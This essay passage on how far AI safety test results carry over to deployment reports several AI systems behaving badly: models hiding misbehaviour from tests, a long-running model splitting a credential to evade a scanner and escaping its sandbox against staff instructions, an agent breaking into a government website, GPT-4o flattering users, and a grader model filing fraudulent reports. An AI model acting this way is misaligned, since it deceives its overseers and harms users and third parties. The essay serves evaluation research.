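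*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of evaluation, argues that recognising real use is more dangerous than recognising tests. A misaligned model that recognises 99% of tests and decides what to do case by case would miss about ten in a set of 1,000, and a single bad result might be enough to stop its release. But a model that misbehaved only when it was sure that a situation was real would pass every test, even if it never recognised one. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests would be zero whatever its rate in deployment, so no multiplier could convert the test rate into the deployment rate.

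For this to happen, a model would need hidden aims and would have to reason about the whole course of its testing and use. According to the essay, training against visible signs of misalignment might produce similar caution without such reasoning. None of the measurements from 2026 shows a model behaving this way. Mythos 5 attacked in tests and left a record of its reasoning that researchers could read.

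### Partial answers

Replay partly addresses both worries. Because it draws on real conversations, its sample should include some of the situations that a model would be most confident were real. Evaluators could then catch a model that misbehaved only in those situations, if they were common enough to appear in the sample and the replay reproduced whatever made them convincing. Reproducing this seems achievable for text alone, but an agent might recognize a replay from its simulated tools.

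*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup for agents whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. The researchers measured this ability directly, which is stronger evidence than a model not mentioning a test. The result applies only to those models, though, and the rise in statements about fabricated tools from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra suggests that evaluators will have to repeat the check with each generation.

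The safe-to-dangerous argument is also strongest for a model with unlimited ability, which no current model has. Evaluators may be able to establish an upper limit on what a particular model can detect and make their tests realistic enough that a model at that limit couldn't tell them from deployment. One proposal is to have human *red-teamers*, people who try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses, look for ways to tell the tests from deployment. If skilled people with the same information as the model and plenty of time can't do it, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The estimated limit could be too low if the red-teamers miss a method that the model finds, and a model may have read about far more evaluations than any person has.

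### Why capability tests need less trust

Hubinger argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that evaluators can make weaker assumptions when they test what a model can do (capability) than when they test what it would choose to do (alignment). But if evaluators simply give a model a set of tasks, both kinds of test depend on the model not deliberately adjusting its answers. Hubinger doubts that this assumption will hold for advanced models, because he expects a cautious model to be better at telling tests from deployment than evaluators are at disguising the tests.

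To measure a capability, evaluators can train the model on the task before they test it. If the model has been holding back, the training should stop it from doing so, since it pushes the model towards success. The evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Training on worked examples avoids that problem. The evaluators randomly split a set of questions with known answers, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To hide an ability from this kind of test, the model would have to interfere with how training changes it. Hubinger thinks that this would be very difficult, and that such tests will probably remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability.

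The method needs worked examples, so people must be able to do the task themselves, at least in a simpler form. The score also measures what the model can do after training on the task, which may be more than it can do as supplied to customers. For a dangerous capability, an overestimate is the safer error. A model that still fails after thorough training on a task is unlikely to manage it in deployment without that training.

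The same remedy doesn't work for alignment tests. Training a model to behave well in the test's scenarios would change the tendency evaluators want to measure, and Anthropic's blackmail tests showed that the improvement may not extend to other situations. Hubinger proposes examining how a model works internally instead, but he concedes that nobody knows how to judge reliably whether researchers who do this have understood the model.

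In 2023 Hubinger thought that good alignment tests could wait, because most models weren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe even if they tried. There is less reason to wait now. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic also described the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. A capability test can show that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but for a model as capable as Mythos 5.1, the developer also needs evidence of how it will behave.

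## Incidents that pre-release tests missed

Developers have sometimes discovered how a model behaves only after testing and releasing it. Reports of these incidents can show that a kind of failure is possible and explain how tests missed it. But they can't establish how often tests miss failures, because companies rarely report on models that passed their tests and then behaved as expected.

Companies don't report every failure either. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI chose not to disclose the edits because they resembled incidents it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover such events. Some failures may also go unnoticed.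 METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes no case of an agent effectively disabling its monitors or erasing the evidence from its logs, but METR might never have heard of such a case.

Even when every incident is counted, the incident rate depends on which transcripts are included in the total. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000. A fourth case was later found in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the search covered far more transcripts, not because the models behaved differently. Neither rate applies to deployment,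 because all four cases happened during tests, as did the UK AISI incident.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Staff talked to the model, and OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one.

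The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like OpenAI's update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update to everyone on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

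The A/B test missed the problem because OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone, and flattery often pleases people. Unrealistic inputs can't explain the failure, since the test used real people with their own requests. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same favourable result with a smaller margin of error. Grading a sample of those users' conversations for sycophancy would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

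OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, so training and testing missed the same problem. Other changes in the update may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI has since developed a way to find unknown failures from users' reactions, in which a reasoning model can search real conversations for signs that something went wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). This should work well for mistakes that annoy people, but probably less well for flattery they enjoy. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results were good.

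### A model that kept trying

The second case concerns a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Tests intended for models that work for shorter periods can miss what a persistent model does. OpenAI does not report any scores from its tests.

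In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that graded submissions. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while the program ran, and wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this.

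OpenAI's main example comes from an internal evaluation rather than ordinary work. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other people had already copied the model's technique.

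Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will get past the barrier in about 9.6% of tests that allow ten attempts and about 63% of jobs that allow 100, less than the 96% predicted by multiplying the test result by ten. The real relation is probably less regular, because OpenAI found that its models also became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which could raise the risk per attempt.

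OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run.

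Replaying known failures can't show how the safeguards will handle new kinds of failure. But OpenAI found that when the model improved on the tests based on incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. The direction of the change carried over from the tests to deployment, though the company gives no figures for how large the effect was. As of July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier.

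### Hospital data and a lenient grader

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One case from June includes a record of how an automated grader scored the work.

OpenAI gave an internal model a research task, and another AI model graded its responses as correct or incorrect. The internal model tried to get data on hospital beds from a government website, which blocked its request. It then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data without permission. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. OpenAI rated the incident as critical.

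The grader didn't consistently count the break-in as a fault, but the website's owner would care how the agent got the data, even if its answer was good. Unlike in the flattery incident, the agent could do real damage during the test, without a release, because it had access to the live internet.

A lenient grader can distort capability scores as well. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 research tasks, 15 of them by breaking into something. A customer whose systems reliably prevent break-ins should expect it to complete about 45. The 60% score overstates the agent's useful ability and does not show the break-ins.

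If developers use such grades in training, they may also make the behaviour more common. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program rewards cheating it doesn't detect, which makes the cheating more likely next time. Bengio was writing about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. Calculator hacking may have begun similarly, with a reward for appearing to search.

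These runs could also exaggerate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies put much of the blame for that summer's incidents on mistakes that gave agents online access and on very difficult or even impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. Customers presumably set fewer impossible tasks than test writers do.

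In response to the hospital-data case and others, OpenAI said it had cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Cutting off the internet makes tests safer but less like deployment. Better grading depends on graders that developers can trust, but on October 6 one of OpenAI's grader models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

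### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing outcomes

When a developer withholds a model because of bad test results, it can't find out whether the model would have behaved the same way in deployment. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026).

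GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious trouble for users, or its faults might have been less serious than the tests suggested. OpenAI could run the model on old conversations to forecast its behaviour, but nobody can compare the forecast with public use unless OpenAI releases the model.

Decisions like this one bias any translation factor that a developer calculates from released models. Suppose 100 candidate models each give unsafe answers to 5% of test prompts. In real use, half of them would give 5 unsafe answers per 100,000 and the other half 50, an average of 27.5. After hearing from expert testers and running a small internal trial, the developer rejects 40 of the 50 worse models and none of the better ones. The 60 released models average 12.5 unsafe answers per 100,000.

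A factor based on those 60 models is accurate for a candidate that has passed every check, but it underestimates the expected rate by more than half for one that has only taken the test. A developer who used the factor to argue that the other checks were unnecessary would be unknowingly relying on those checks.

Luck in the test causes an error in the opposite direction. If a model's true rate on such prompts is 10% and the limit is 9%, it can pass with a lucky score of 8%. Dividing its rate in deployment by 8 instead of 10 makes the factor 25% too high. The same selection bias makes baseball's factors too low, but the direction is reversed here because a lower safety score is better. A developer can't tell from released models alone which of the two errors is larger. It also has no outcomes for models that scored well above the limit, so it has to extrapolate the fitted line to those scores.

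Better release checks can reduce the evidence on how well test results transfer to deployment. GPT-4o's flattery is publicly documented because OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts. Under the rules OpenAI adopted afterwards, it might have withheld the update, which would have protected users but left no evidence of how misleading the favourable scores were. A limited internal trial, like the one for the long-task model, can provide some of this evidence at lower risk than a public release.

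### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Tests for catastrophic risk have even fewer outcomes to compare with, since no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these tests are meant to predict. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic therefore had to argue from indirect evidence that the risk from misaligned models was low. It argued partly that experience with its earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones.

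Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

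METR's distinction matters for the next model. The chance of a catastrophe can be written as

risk = P(the model could cause it) × P(it would, if it could)

If the first probability is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the second is unknown. If a later model raises the first probability to 50% and the second is still unknown, the risk could be as high as 50%.

Evidence about the second probability is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

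Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and an improvement in method, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic listed several limitations in the report, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

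METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate AI research had saturated, so they could no longer measure much further improvement.
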